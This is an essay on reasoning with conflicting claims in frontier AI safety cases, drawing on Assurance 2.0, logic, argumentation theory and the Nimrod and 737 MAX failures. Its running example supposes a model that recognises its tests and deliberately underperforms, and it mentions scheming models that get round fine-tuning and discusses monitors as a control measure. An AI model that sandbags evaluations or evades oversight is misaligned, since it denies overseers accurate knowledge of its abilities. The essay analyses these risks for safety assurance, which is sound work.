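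Even a sound argument can receive a very low total confidence. If every claim rests on four others through four levels, there are 256 claims at the bottom. With a confidence of 0.99 in each, multiplication gives the top claim less than 0.08, and adding the doubts gives it zero. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that longer arguments aren't necessarily worse, because extra steps can also make the evidence for each step stronger. For example, the guidelines for aircraft software require developers of the more critical programs to write detailed requirements between the general ones and the code, because people can check two small steps more reliably than one large one.

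They also accept that assessors may disagree widely about the starting figures, and that the totals are probably too low. They would use the figures mainly to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare versions of it. Hobbs and colleagues take a similar approach and use ratios instead of absolute values, partly because software can turn several rough guesses into a figure with seven decimal places. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers the Assurance 2.0 calculation a reasonable choice for people who want to build on its soundness check and need only a rough analysis.

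A rough figure can still matter, because the safety of a system over its whole life may depend on it. Let *P* be the confidence that a system has no fault capable of causing a critical failure, and let *f* be the probability that a faulty system fails each time someone uses it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the probability of getting through *n* independent uses without a critical failure as:

*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

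Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. A confidence of 0.9 therefore gives at least a 90 per cent chance of no critical failure over any number of uses. But among ten types of aircraft approved on that basis, we should expect about one to have a fault. The rest of the assurance has to come from experience, first with test flights and a small fleet, then with more aircraft as the fleet grows.

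Bloomfield and Rushby need a starting confidence above 0.9 to get useful results from this method. They admit that this may be hard to reach with the general calculations, and they expect people to base the final judgement on several grounds. In the invented example, the first line can contribute at most 0.3 as long as the figures for B and C stay the same, so a board that wants 0.9 would have to get it from E.

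## What still follows from conflicting claims, and how to repair them

A conflict limits how confident a board can be in its claims and affects what the board can deduce from them. In ordinary logic, contradictory premises prove every statement, including both T and its denial. While A, B and C conflict, anyone reasoning from them must set aside some of the premises or some of the rules of inference, and someone must eventually repair the conflict.

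### How a contradiction proves everything

If A is true, the tests brought out the model's full ability. If B and C are true, they didn't. Let X be any statement at all, such as "the model has stolen a submarine". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* credits the logician C. I. Lewis with a short proof, which here gives us X:

1. A is true. (This is a premise.)
2. A is false. (This follows from B and C.)
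3. A is true or X is true. (This follows from step 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.)
4. X is true. (This follows from steps 2 and 3, because step 2 rules out A.)

Logicians call this result explosion. Step 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, a rule people use every day. Explosion also follows more directly from the definition of validity. An argument is valid if it can't have all true premises and a false conclusion. If the premises can't all be true, the argument is therefore valid whatever its conclusion is.

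The argument is valid whether we replace X with T or with "T is false". This matters for safety cases because Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, read a safety argument as a logical proof of its top claim. They ask first whether the argument is valid, then whether it is sound, meaning that its premises are also true. An argument that needs A, B and C can't be sound, because those claims can't all be true. But while software can check validity, people have to judge soundness by reading and thinking.

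The validity check in Assurance 2.0 checks structure. The diagram must be connected, have one top claim, and end in evidence or assumptions. Until someone adds a defeater, every step has the form "if these claims are true, so is that one", and nothing in the diagram states that a claim is false. The software therefore treats A, B and C as three labels, and a diagram that used all three as premises could pass. The danger is that nobody notices the conflict, whereas the danger with a theorem prover is that it proves T from the contradiction alone.

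A team with contradictory premises can use whichever one suits it, which is a more realistic problem than the unlikely case of someone deliberately arguing for T by explosion. Suppose the team relies on A to treat low test scores as proof of inability. Later the model gives an alarming answer in the same tests, and the team relies on B to dismiss it, arguing that the model had detected the test. Each step sounds reasonable, and the system looks safe both times.

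### Keeping what every consistent part supports

In 1970, the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to reason from inconsistent premises without first deciding which of them are false. We find every consistent group of claims that would become inconsistent if we added any other claim from the set. We then keep only the conclusions that follow from every one of these groups.

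The five claims in the invented example have three such parts. The assumption that the tasks covered every relevant ability isn't involved in the conflict, so it belongs to all three parts.

| Claim dropped | Claims kept | Does T follow? | Would T follow without E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | yes, from E | no |
| B | A, C, D, E | yes, from E and also from A and D | yes, from A and D |
| C | A, B, D, E | yes, from E and also from A and D | yes, from A and D |

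T follows whichever claim is dropped, so the board may keep it. Without E, T would not follow when A is dropped, and the board would have to give T up. A looser rule would keep anything that follows from at least one consistent part, but it would be useless here because it would let the board keep both A and the denial of A, which B and C support.

Applying the strict rule doesn't require listing every largest consistent part. Ten separate conflicts of three claims each would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such parts. A claim that belongs to no smallest conflicting set belongs to every largest consistent part, so a conclusion drawn only from such claims still holds under the strict rule.

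The rule can still lead us to conclusions we have no evidence for. Each part in the table keeps two of the claims A, B and C, so the rule lets us conclude that at least two of them are true. But the model might not recognise these tests, and might still fail to show its full ability because the testers gave it too little time. In that case, both A and B would be false.

The result also depends on how people write the claims. Suppose someone combines A and E in one sentence: "The tests brought out the model's full ability, and the deployment gives it no dangerous access." Dropping A now means dropping E too, and T no longer follows from every part. A team that wants to know what still follows when its claims conflict should therefore split them as finely as it can.

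E must not conflict with other claims either. If another team reports that the model got past the access controls last week, one of the largest consistent parts contains neither A nor E, so T no longer follows.

### Logics that contain the damage

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Some supporters of such logics think a few contradictions are true. A safety engineer needs only the more modest view, held by other supporters, that contradictions always come from human error and that a logic should limit what can be inferred from them until someone corrects the error.

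Any such logic has to block Lewis's proof somewhere, usually by giving up disjunctive syllogism. This is a serious loss, because engineers rely on the rule constantly. For example, if they know that either the pump or the sensor failed, and the pump is fine, they conclude that the sensor failed.

Losing disjunctive syllogism could do more damage in a safety case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) interprets each step of an argument as "either one of the lower claims is false, or the upper claim is true". Getting from the lower claims to the upper one then uses disjunctive syllogism, so without that rule no step in the safety case would work. Relevant logic, a paraconsistent family, avoids this by giving "if" a different meaning, but the board would then have to learn a new logic to read its own safety case.

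In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski took a different approach. He imagined a discussion in which people contradict one another, and he didn't allow anyone to join their statements with "and". But a safety argument has to join its claims, as we saw with Kyburg's answer to the lottery. Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed adaptive logics, in which the rules can change as the reasoning goes on. When a contradiction turns up, a reasoner may, for example, delete a line of the proof. A sensible team would do much the same anyway, reasoning normally and striking out whatever depends on A once A is in doubt.

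Bryson Brown and Graham Priest devised a method called chunk and permeate to explain how early calculus got correct answers from infinitesimals. They divide the reasoning into internally consistent chunks and specify what may pass from one chunk to the next. In the earlier slope calculation, the division by ε happens in one chunk, where ε isn't zero, and only its result passes into a second chunk, where ε is zero.

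A developer could put A and D in one chunk and B and C in another. This separates interpreting the scores from planning the next tests, as discussed earlier, and the same objection applies if the board takes "the model lacks dangerous abilities" from A's chunk and uses it to conclude T. Mathematicians had reason to trust the slopes they got from infinitesimals because they could check them in other ways. The board has no such independent check on A, so it should use outside A's chunk only conclusions that would hold without A.

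### Arguments that attack each other

In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how much one can work out from nothing more than a list of which arguments attack which. An argumentation framework consists of some arguments and the attacks between them. An attack from one argument on another means that anyone who accepts the first has a reason to reject the second. Dung then defined several kinds of extension, which are sets of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. The definitions needed here are these:

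- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set **defends** an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- To build the **grounded extension**, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that these defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

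One argument attributes the model's low test scores to a lack of ability, and another attributes them to the model holding back. Each argument attacks the other. Each is an admissible set by itself, because it attacks its only attacker. The two together are not conflict-free, so no extension contains both. The grounded extension contains neither, since each has an attacker and no other argument defends it.

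A developer could truthfully report that each of these arguments is acceptable, and a careless reader might conclude that both are acceptable together. The report would be more useful if it named the set in which each argument is acceptable.

If we add the access argument, that T is true because of E, it belongs to the grounded extension because nothing attacks it. T then has support whatever explains the scores. If the developer also runs a new test that the model can't recognise, and the scores are just as low, the argument from this test attacks the holding-back argument and is itself unattacked. The grounded extension then includes the access argument, the new argument, and the inability argument, because the new argument defends the inability argument.

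These results depend on the list of attacks being complete. If we enter A, B and C as three separate arguments, none of them attacks another, since any two can be true together. The grounded extension would then contain all three, even though they can't all be true. To capture the conflict, we have to add the arguments "B and C, so not A", "A and C, so not B" and "A and B, so not C", and let each one attack every argument that uses the claim it denies. The largest admissible sets then match the three largest consistent parts in the table above.

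If the team instead thinks of B and C only as defeaters of A, it will probably draw a single attack, on A. The framework will then reject A and keep B and C. This may be a good default, since the developer has to make the case for safety. But the team should choose it deliberately, because logic alone gives no reason to prefer B and C to A.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, discusses Carneades, a program that weighs the arguments for a conclusion against those opposing it. One of its settings accepts a conclusion if some argument for it outweighs every opposing argument that still stands. Rushby wants a stricter standard for a finished safety case, in which no opposing argument still stands.

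### How Assurance 2.0 treats a defeater

Bloomfield and colleagues would rather find and settle the remaining disputes in a safety case's argument than work out what follows from contradictory premises, which they think is mostly the wrong job for a safety case. In their method, a defeater starts as a doubt, which may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone attaches it to a claim, a step or a piece of evidence, and must investigate it later.

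The investigation produces a small argument called a subcase. If the subcase shows that the defeater is true, the team has *sustained* it and must change the main argument, and perhaps the system too. If the subcase shows that the defeater is false, the team has *refuted* it, and the main argument stands. The team can refute a defeater by finding a defeater for it, but merely denying it isn't enough, since "it isn't true that A is false" only repeats A.

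Each claim is marked true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported while any defeater affecting it is true or uninvestigated, regardless of the evidence for the claim, and so is every claim above it that depends on it. A single typed doubt is therefore enough to delay a safety case, and nobody can close the case by ignoring that doubt.

An ordinary defeater can't make a claim false, because it may only cast doubt on the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate category for defeaters that exactly deny a claim, and sustaining one of these does make the claim false. The claim above it then becomes unsupported rather than false, because a claim can still be true when something offered to help prove it is false. The report describes these rules for false claims in detail, but in May 2024 the software didn't yet apply them.

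They illustrate the method with an electrician who has installed a light. The top claim, that the light is OK, depends on the bulb, the switch and the wiring each being OK, and on a further claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer attaches a defeater to this further claim, because any of the three parts might work now but soon fail. The team finds that the bulb is a long-life LED, which resolves the doubt about the bulb. But nobody has checked how long the switch or the wiring will last, so the defeater remains open and the top claim is unsupported. The right response is to extend the main argument to cover future failures.

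Assurance 2.0 is stricter about the invented example than Rescher and Manor's rule. T has two lines of argument, either of which would be enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues advise treating alternative lines as though both had to succeed. Otherwise a team could develop only one, and the assessors would have nothing to fall back on if they disliked it. Under this advice, the open defeater against A leaves T unsupported even though E is true. A board that wants to rely on E alone has to remove the line about ability from the argument, so that everyone can see T now has only one line.

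A finished safety case has no active defeaters. The team has refuted each one, changed the argument to deal with it, or accepted it as a residual doubt. The old defeaters can stay in the file as commentary, and the software can hide them. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether evaluators should see them. Their colleague Shankar says a safety argument is "a brief, not a debate", but evaluators with doubts of their own may want to know whether the developers considered them.

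### Repairing the conflict

Sometimes narrowing a claim is enough to resolve the conflict. Suppose the model showed signs of recognising 60 of the 100 test tasks. The developer could restrict A to the other 40, restrict B to the 60, and keep C. All three claims can then be true. But the board can no longer learn much about what the model can do from its failures on the 60 tasks, so the developer has to show that the remaining 40 cover every ability that matters. If all the biology tasks were among the 60, the argument would not cover the model's abilities in biology.

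If narrowing would cost too much, the developer can look for evidence that decides the matter. Good evidence has to be more likely if one explanation is true than if the other is. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a measure of this, due to the statistician I. J. Good:

**weight = log (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)**

Suppose the only alternative to the claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities is that it has them and hides them in tests it recognises. It would fail the existing tests about 98 per cent of the time either way, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero, however many tests the developer runs. On a test the model can't recognise, it would still fail 98 per cent of the time if it lacked the ability, but perhaps only 10 per cent of the time if it had been hiding it. The ratio is then 9.8, so a failure would support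 the claim. These figures are invented, and Rushby doesn't expect most teams to calculate such weights. The comparison is still worth making before running more tests.

In Assurance 2.0, evidence with a large positive weight makes a claim true, evidence with a large negative weight makes it false, and evidence with a weight near zero leaves it unsupported. If the model did much better on the new test, A would be false and the first line of argument would fail. If it did no better, the developer would have reason to keep A and B and to conclude that C doesn't hold for this model. Either way, the developer needs good evidence that the model didn't recognise the new test, because otherwise the same conflict would arise again.

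A developer can also withdraw a claim. Withdrawing A removes the board's first line of argument, but it is honest and quick. Withdrawing B would be dishonest if somebody had seen the model recognise the tests, because the observation remains true even if the safety case omits it. C may be easier to give up if it was only a guess.

Redesigning the system can make the disputed claim unnecessary. The developer might remove the model's access to the internet, or add a monitor, a separate and much simpler program that watches for dangerous behaviour and stops it. Rushby explains why simplicity matters. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 uses, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the monitor contains any fault at all. The probability that a use causes a failure the monitor misses is then at most 1 in 100,000. We couldn't multiply the failure rates of two complicated systems in this way,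 because they might tend to fail on the same occasions. The calculation works only if the monitor is simple enough that people can be confident it has no faults, and a large language model used as a monitor probably isn't.

Adding parts to a system adds claims to its safety case. If a system has two subsystems and needs only one of them, the safety case must argue that one will always be working. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it must also cover the situation in which both are working, because they might interfere with each other.

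### Recording a residual doubt

When nobody can settle a doubt, the board may accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that tolerates two faults. There are good reasons to think no mission will involve more than two, but one could. The engineers should estimate the risk by multiplying the likelihood of a third fault by the harm it would do. They may then accept the risk, as long as they do so consciously and record their decision in the safety case.

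The software then treats the accepted defeater as false, just as if the team had refuted it, and T can become true again. A board could therefore close any safety case by accepting every open defeater. The safeguard is the written justification, which has to show that the risk is tolerable.

The justification for the conflict over A depends on what T rests on. If the board needs the first line of argument, the doubt about A isn't small. The earlier figures for B and C imply a probability of at least 0.7 that A is false, and the harm in question is severe. If T rests on E alone, a mistake about A makes no difference to this deployment, and the board could reasonably record the doubt and proceed. It should also record that no later decision may use A without reopening the question.

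Some risks are hard to estimate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers an argument that a developer could take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack: one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. To accept a residual doubt about whether monitoring would detect the attack within a day, someone has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody knows what new kinds of attack will look like. The paper finds no method in Assurance 2.0 for making this estimate, and suggests paying more attention to resilience, meaning how well people could withstand an attack they failed to foresee.

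A count of resolved doubts doesn't measure how serious the remaining ones are. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a tally called a Baconian probability, in which a safety case with 39 of 40 defeaters, or doubts, resolved scores 39|40. The score would be the same whether the unresolved defeater was a missing page number or the argument that the model deliberately underperformed in every test. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early statement of the method, instead relates confidence to both the number and the severity of the doubts that people have dealt with.

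### Which defeaters to investigate first

A large safety case may have dozens of open defeaters, and the team can't investigate them all at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which dates from 2025, contains a proposal for putting them in order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step.
2. Go on to those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes could make other work useless.
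3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1. *Probability* is how likely the defeater is to turn out true, *impact* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it, and *effort* is how much work the investigation would take. Each has a weight, *w*, which the team chooses beforehand:

**score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) ÷ (*w*₃ × effort)**

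The paper tries this on two defeaters to the seven-day argument, using hypothetical figures and setting every weight to 1:

| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack may go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate the detection problem first, because it is more likely to be real, matters more, and takes less work.

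The formula is less helpful when these considerations conflict. Because it adds probability to impact, a defeater with no impact can still rank highly. For example, one with a probability of 0.9, no impact and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank above both defeaters in the table. The paper notes that the impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and recommends testing how much the ranking depends on the weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be a simpler fix, since a defeater with no impact would then score zero.

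The formula also assumes that defeaters are independent, but B and C are not. Neither casts doubt on A without the other, so refuting either one would remove the whole challenge. If the team scores them separately, it will count the same benefit twice. The paper lists several kinds of dependence, including defeaters that people should assess as a group, but leaves the method for later work. A sensible team would give a smallest conflicting set one score and begin with whichever of its claims is easiest to test.

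The same paper estimated the probabilities with a panel of language models in place of human experts, running the panel ten times for each of eight defeaters to a cyber safety case. Seven defeaters received estimates between 62 and 73 per cent. The eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, received 19 per cent. The estimates varied little between runs, but they could still be wrong, because the panel can make the same mistake every time. The low figure for scheming deserves particular caution, since a team that used it would postpone addressing the defeater that most resembles B and C.

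### Tolerating a conflict while the work goes on

Software engineers have argued for decades that a project shouldn't stop every time two documents disagree. In 1991, Robert Balzer proposed leaving inconsistent data in a system but marking it to alert people and programs that it is suspect. The markers also keep the data away from programs that would go wrong using it, while everything else carries on.

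In 2000, Bashar Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and Alessandra Russo went further, arguing that keeping every description of a system consistent at all times is counterproductive because it can force people to commit to design decisions too early and make it harder for separate teams to work in parallel. In their view, a team that finds an inconsistency should work out where it is and what kind it is, then decide whether to resolve it at once, put it off, work around it, make it less severe, or leave it because it isn't worth fixing. The team should then keep watching, because a later change could make a harmless inconsistency harmful.

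This is good advice for people drafting a safety case. The test team and the evaluation team can disagree about A for months, and that may be useful. If a manager forced them to agree in the first week, whoever was more senior would probably win, and the safety case would lose either A or the evidence against it. With a marker on A, the team working on access controls can continue, because its work doesn't use A. Anyone about to conclude that the model lacks dangerous abilities will see the marker and stop.

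But signing a safety case is different from drafting one. Bloomfield and Rushby would tolerate uninvestigated doubts during construction, but want them resolved for the final evaluation. Rushby similarly lets a step merely suggest its conclusion while people are still working on the argument, but not once the argument is finished.

One reason is that mistakes in a draft do little harm. If the teams find out in June that A was false, they can correct the draft they wrote in March, and nobody outside has relied on it. After the board signs T, the model goes into use, and a correction may come too late to prevent harm.

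Another reason is that the markers help only people who read the document. The engineers who draft a safety case see each claim together with the doubts about it, but most of the people who act on the signed version see only T. They can't avoid relying on A, because they don't know that T depends on it.

Delaying a resolution during drafting also gives people time to find the evidence that will settle the question. If the conflict is still open at sign-off, the board can postpone the decision, remove the disputed line of argument, or accept the doubt and record why its risk is tolerable. It can't justify signing all three claims together on the grounds that the teams worked happily with them for months.

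## Why outside review needs more than the authors' agreement

Most people who depend on a board's approval never sat on the board. A regulator may have to license the system, an independent adviser may have to check the argument, and the public has to live with the result. Suppose the developer tells them that its own staff consider A, B and C compatible. The staff may well be sincere, and may even have good reasons, but it is much less clear how anyone else should use that information.

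I think it is mostly right that acceptance by the authors' community, even if it has value there, gives outsiders no assurance about a set of safety claims. But each of the three reasons for this conclusion proves less than it seems to. The first is that outsiders don't share the authors' compatibility criteria, which may not be written down anywhere. The second is that outsiders can't check a set of claims that supports opposite conclusions, or hold its authors to it. The third is that the people who bear the risk took no part in accepting the set.

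### How far the argument goes

A regulator who finds conflicting claims on pages 12 and 90 can't tell whether the authors missed the conflict, thought it too small to matter, or had an unstated reason for tolerating it. If the authors publish their criteria for tolerating conflicts, the regulator can check whether they followed them, but not whether the criteria are good. For example, a developer could consistently follow a published rule that allows any conflict its senior staff consider minor.

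Appealing to the standards of safety engineers in general wouldn't help much. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that people make a wide range of claims about what safety cases can do, and ask whether different schools of thought suggest incompatible things. A developer that calls its tolerance normal in the field would have to say which part of the field it means.

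The step about checking is stronger. To check a claim, people work out what they should see if it is true, and then look. As we saw, the regulator might be able to separate A from B and C with a test that the model can't recognise. But a developer that accepts all three can explain either result by citing A if the scores stay low and B and C if they jump. Similarly, if the regulator complains after an accident that A was false, the developer can reply that it disclosed B and C on page 90.

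A defender of the set could object that a contradiction is the easiest thing to fault, because at least one of the claims must be false and the regulator can know this without running any test. That's true, and it would settle the matter if the developer agreed to answer for the whole set. But a developer who defends the set as "compatible" is asking not to be held to all of it at once, so the regulator needs to know which claims the developer relies on for T. If the developer relies only on E, the regulator can test E and hold the developer to it while the argument about the tests continues. This step therefore shows that a developer must name the claims it relies on and that those claims must be consistent, but not that every statement in the file must agree with every other.

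On Gilbert's account, people who jointly commit themselves to a view may rebuke each other for abandoning it. The people who bear the risk are outside that commitment and have neither made nor received such a promise. Their absence can't be the whole objection, since passengers don't take part in accepting a consistent safety case either, and rely on somebody to check it for them. Their absence explains why the check matters so much, but we still need the previous step to show that a conflict between claims can prevent the check.

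The authors' agreement is evidence of what they think, but it can't replace a check by someone else. The Nimrod and Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show what can happen when that check fails, although a lot else went wrong in both cases, so neither shows the effect of a failed check alone.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and was lost, killing all 14 people on board. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had met something very hot in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and the crew couldn't reach. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

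*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, describes at length how the Nimrod safety case went wrong. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These percentages shouldn't be added together because some hazards were in both groups. One of these was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, and nobody had properly assessed it.

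At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave called this misleading and found that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards were still open.

BAE's own list of hazards contradicted the claim "we have assessed every hazard and dealt with it" and showed that it was false. The argument for safety needed that claim. The list didn't contradict "the aircraft is acceptably safe", because an aircraft can be safe even if nobody has assessed a hazard such as H73. Anyone who had counted the open hazards would have seen the problem, even without knowing anything about fuel systems.

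QinetiQ was supposed to review BAE's safety case for the Nimrod independently. Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check the work, and that it didn't ask sensible questions at the handover meetings. The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* states that QinetiQ "also bears a share of responsibility" for the safety case's failure. QinetiQ's agreement therefore added almost nothing to BAE's.

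Haddon-Cave also described how the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. This attitude explains much of what happened. The assumption works very much like an unwritten compatibility criterion, because it lets people treat an open hazard as an unfinished form and accept it alongside a favourable conclusion. A reviewer who doesn't share the assumption would see that the hazard could cause a fire.

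The review traced the dangerous design to modifications made decades before anyone wrote the safety case, so the conflict didn't start the fire. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that a ruptured hot-air duct on another Nimrod, in November 2004, should have been a "wake up call". It also lists wider failures: commercial pressure to find savings, airworthiness management reduced to a part-time duty, and a loss of technical skills. But the false claim of completeness removed one of the last good chances to notice H73. If BAE had openly reported that the job was unfinished, the project team would at least have known what work remained, though it might still not have finished it in time.

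BAE didn't accept that the physical cause was settled. "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined," the company said in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The statement has some merit, since enemy activity cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But the finding about the safety case doesn't depend on the wreckage, because the hazards were open whether or not H73 brought the aircraft down.

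The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The Authority, an independent regulator, began work in April 2010. One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases". I can see why Haddon-Cave wanted the change, because a team asked to show that an aircraft is safe already knows which answer it is supposed to reach.

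### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, wrong data from a single sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS.

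The conflict concerns how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated. Boeing's original limit was 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Two activations that the pilots didn't correct could use all of it, whereas under the original limit it would have taken seven.

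Boeing didn't update the stabiliser's safety assessment in time. Indonesian investigators, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original assessment specified, and concluded that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would therefore not have been able to reassess the safety of the change. The assessment specified at most 0.6 degrees, while the new limit allowed up to 2.5 degrees. The two figures can't both describe the same aircraft, and an engineer who had only the assessment couldn't have known about the second one.

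Boeing and the US transport department's inspector general give different accounts of what Boeing told the FAA, but both could be true. The inspector general found that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the change, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing replied that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that the design had changed and now covered low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general as saying that the FAA's flight-test staff "were aware of this change". Key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training told him they weren't.

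The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and their tone is harsh, but they quote Boeing's replies and many internal emails. The report shows that two incompatible descriptions of MCAS could be in use on the same morning. At 8:00 on 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about it.

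Boeing had also used two descriptions of MCAS. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed. Boeing later pointed out that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new, and the committee accepted that it had sometimes done so.

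These two descriptions are consistent, since MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system and was also new to commercial aircraft. But an outsider who heard only "an addition to Speed Trim" would be less likely to ask for a closer look, and the employees expected this. So even a very good consistency check won't catch everything that goes wrong when authors decide among themselves how to word their claims.

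Even a diligent outsider would also have had difficulty understanding the whole system from Boeing's documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of regulators and other experts, found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The documents were extensive and fragmented, and the safety assessment and the hazard assessment weren't consistently updated. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA similarly concluded that an independent reviewer couldn't have reviewed the safety assessment effectively as a standalone document.

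By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had meant to keep the stabiliser's safety assessment for itself, but in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest revision and delegated the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work independently. It didn't object to delegation itself.

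It would be wrong to blame the two figures for the crashes by themselves. The FAA's own summary of its review of the 737 MAX lists seven main safety issues, and only one of them concerns how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The next table is my own attempt to separate the causes:

| What went wrong | Would consistent documents have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Certification engineers didn't know about the 2.5-degree limit | Yes, if they had read them |
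| The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Perhaps, since the official didn't know about the redesign |
| MCAS relied on one sensor at a time | No, though better-informed engineers might have objected |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly | No |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on many aircraft | No |

The assumption that pilots would respond quickly was probably as important as anything else in the table. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, made separate recommendations about it and noted that Boeing had based it on FAA guidance. A safety assessment that used 2.5 degrees throughout but still assumed a quick response would have been wrong despite being consistent.

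The FAA did miss a chance to intervene because of the conflict. The Joint Authorities team believed that if the FAA had fully understood MCAS, it would likely have required an "issue paper", a document for working through an unusual feature. The team thought this paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to pull the nose up. The team made this judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible.

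Everyone may also have been following the rules. In a draft review, the FAA identified gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no "noncompliances". The inspector general reported in 2021, according to AVweb, that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, and that the limits of those processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. So the documents were acceptable by the criteria of the people involved.

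### What reviewers' rules demand

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, and their rule is the most explicit. Suppose a company's accounts show a loan of £3 million and a letter from its bank shows £5 million. Under International Standard on Auditing 500, which covers audit evidence, an auditor who finds that evidence from two sources is inconsistent must work out what further checks would resolve the matter and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. A related standard, number 230, requires auditors to record how they addressed any information inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter.

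Nobody in the company can satisfy this duty by saying that the finance department is comfortable with both figures. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to settle something important, they usually issue a qualified opinion or no opinion. The rule allows for conflicting evidence, since the auditor didn't create it, but requires somebody to address the conflict before signing.

Under the UK nuclear regulator's safety assessment principles, a safety case should be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its purpose. Its authors should identify its strengths, where it is optimistic or uncertain, and how much that optimism or uncertainty matters. An inspector who applied these principles to the invented example would expect the safety case to include B and C and explain how they affect A. Without B and C the case would be incomplete, and if it included them but left A unchanged,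 it would be hard to call accurate.

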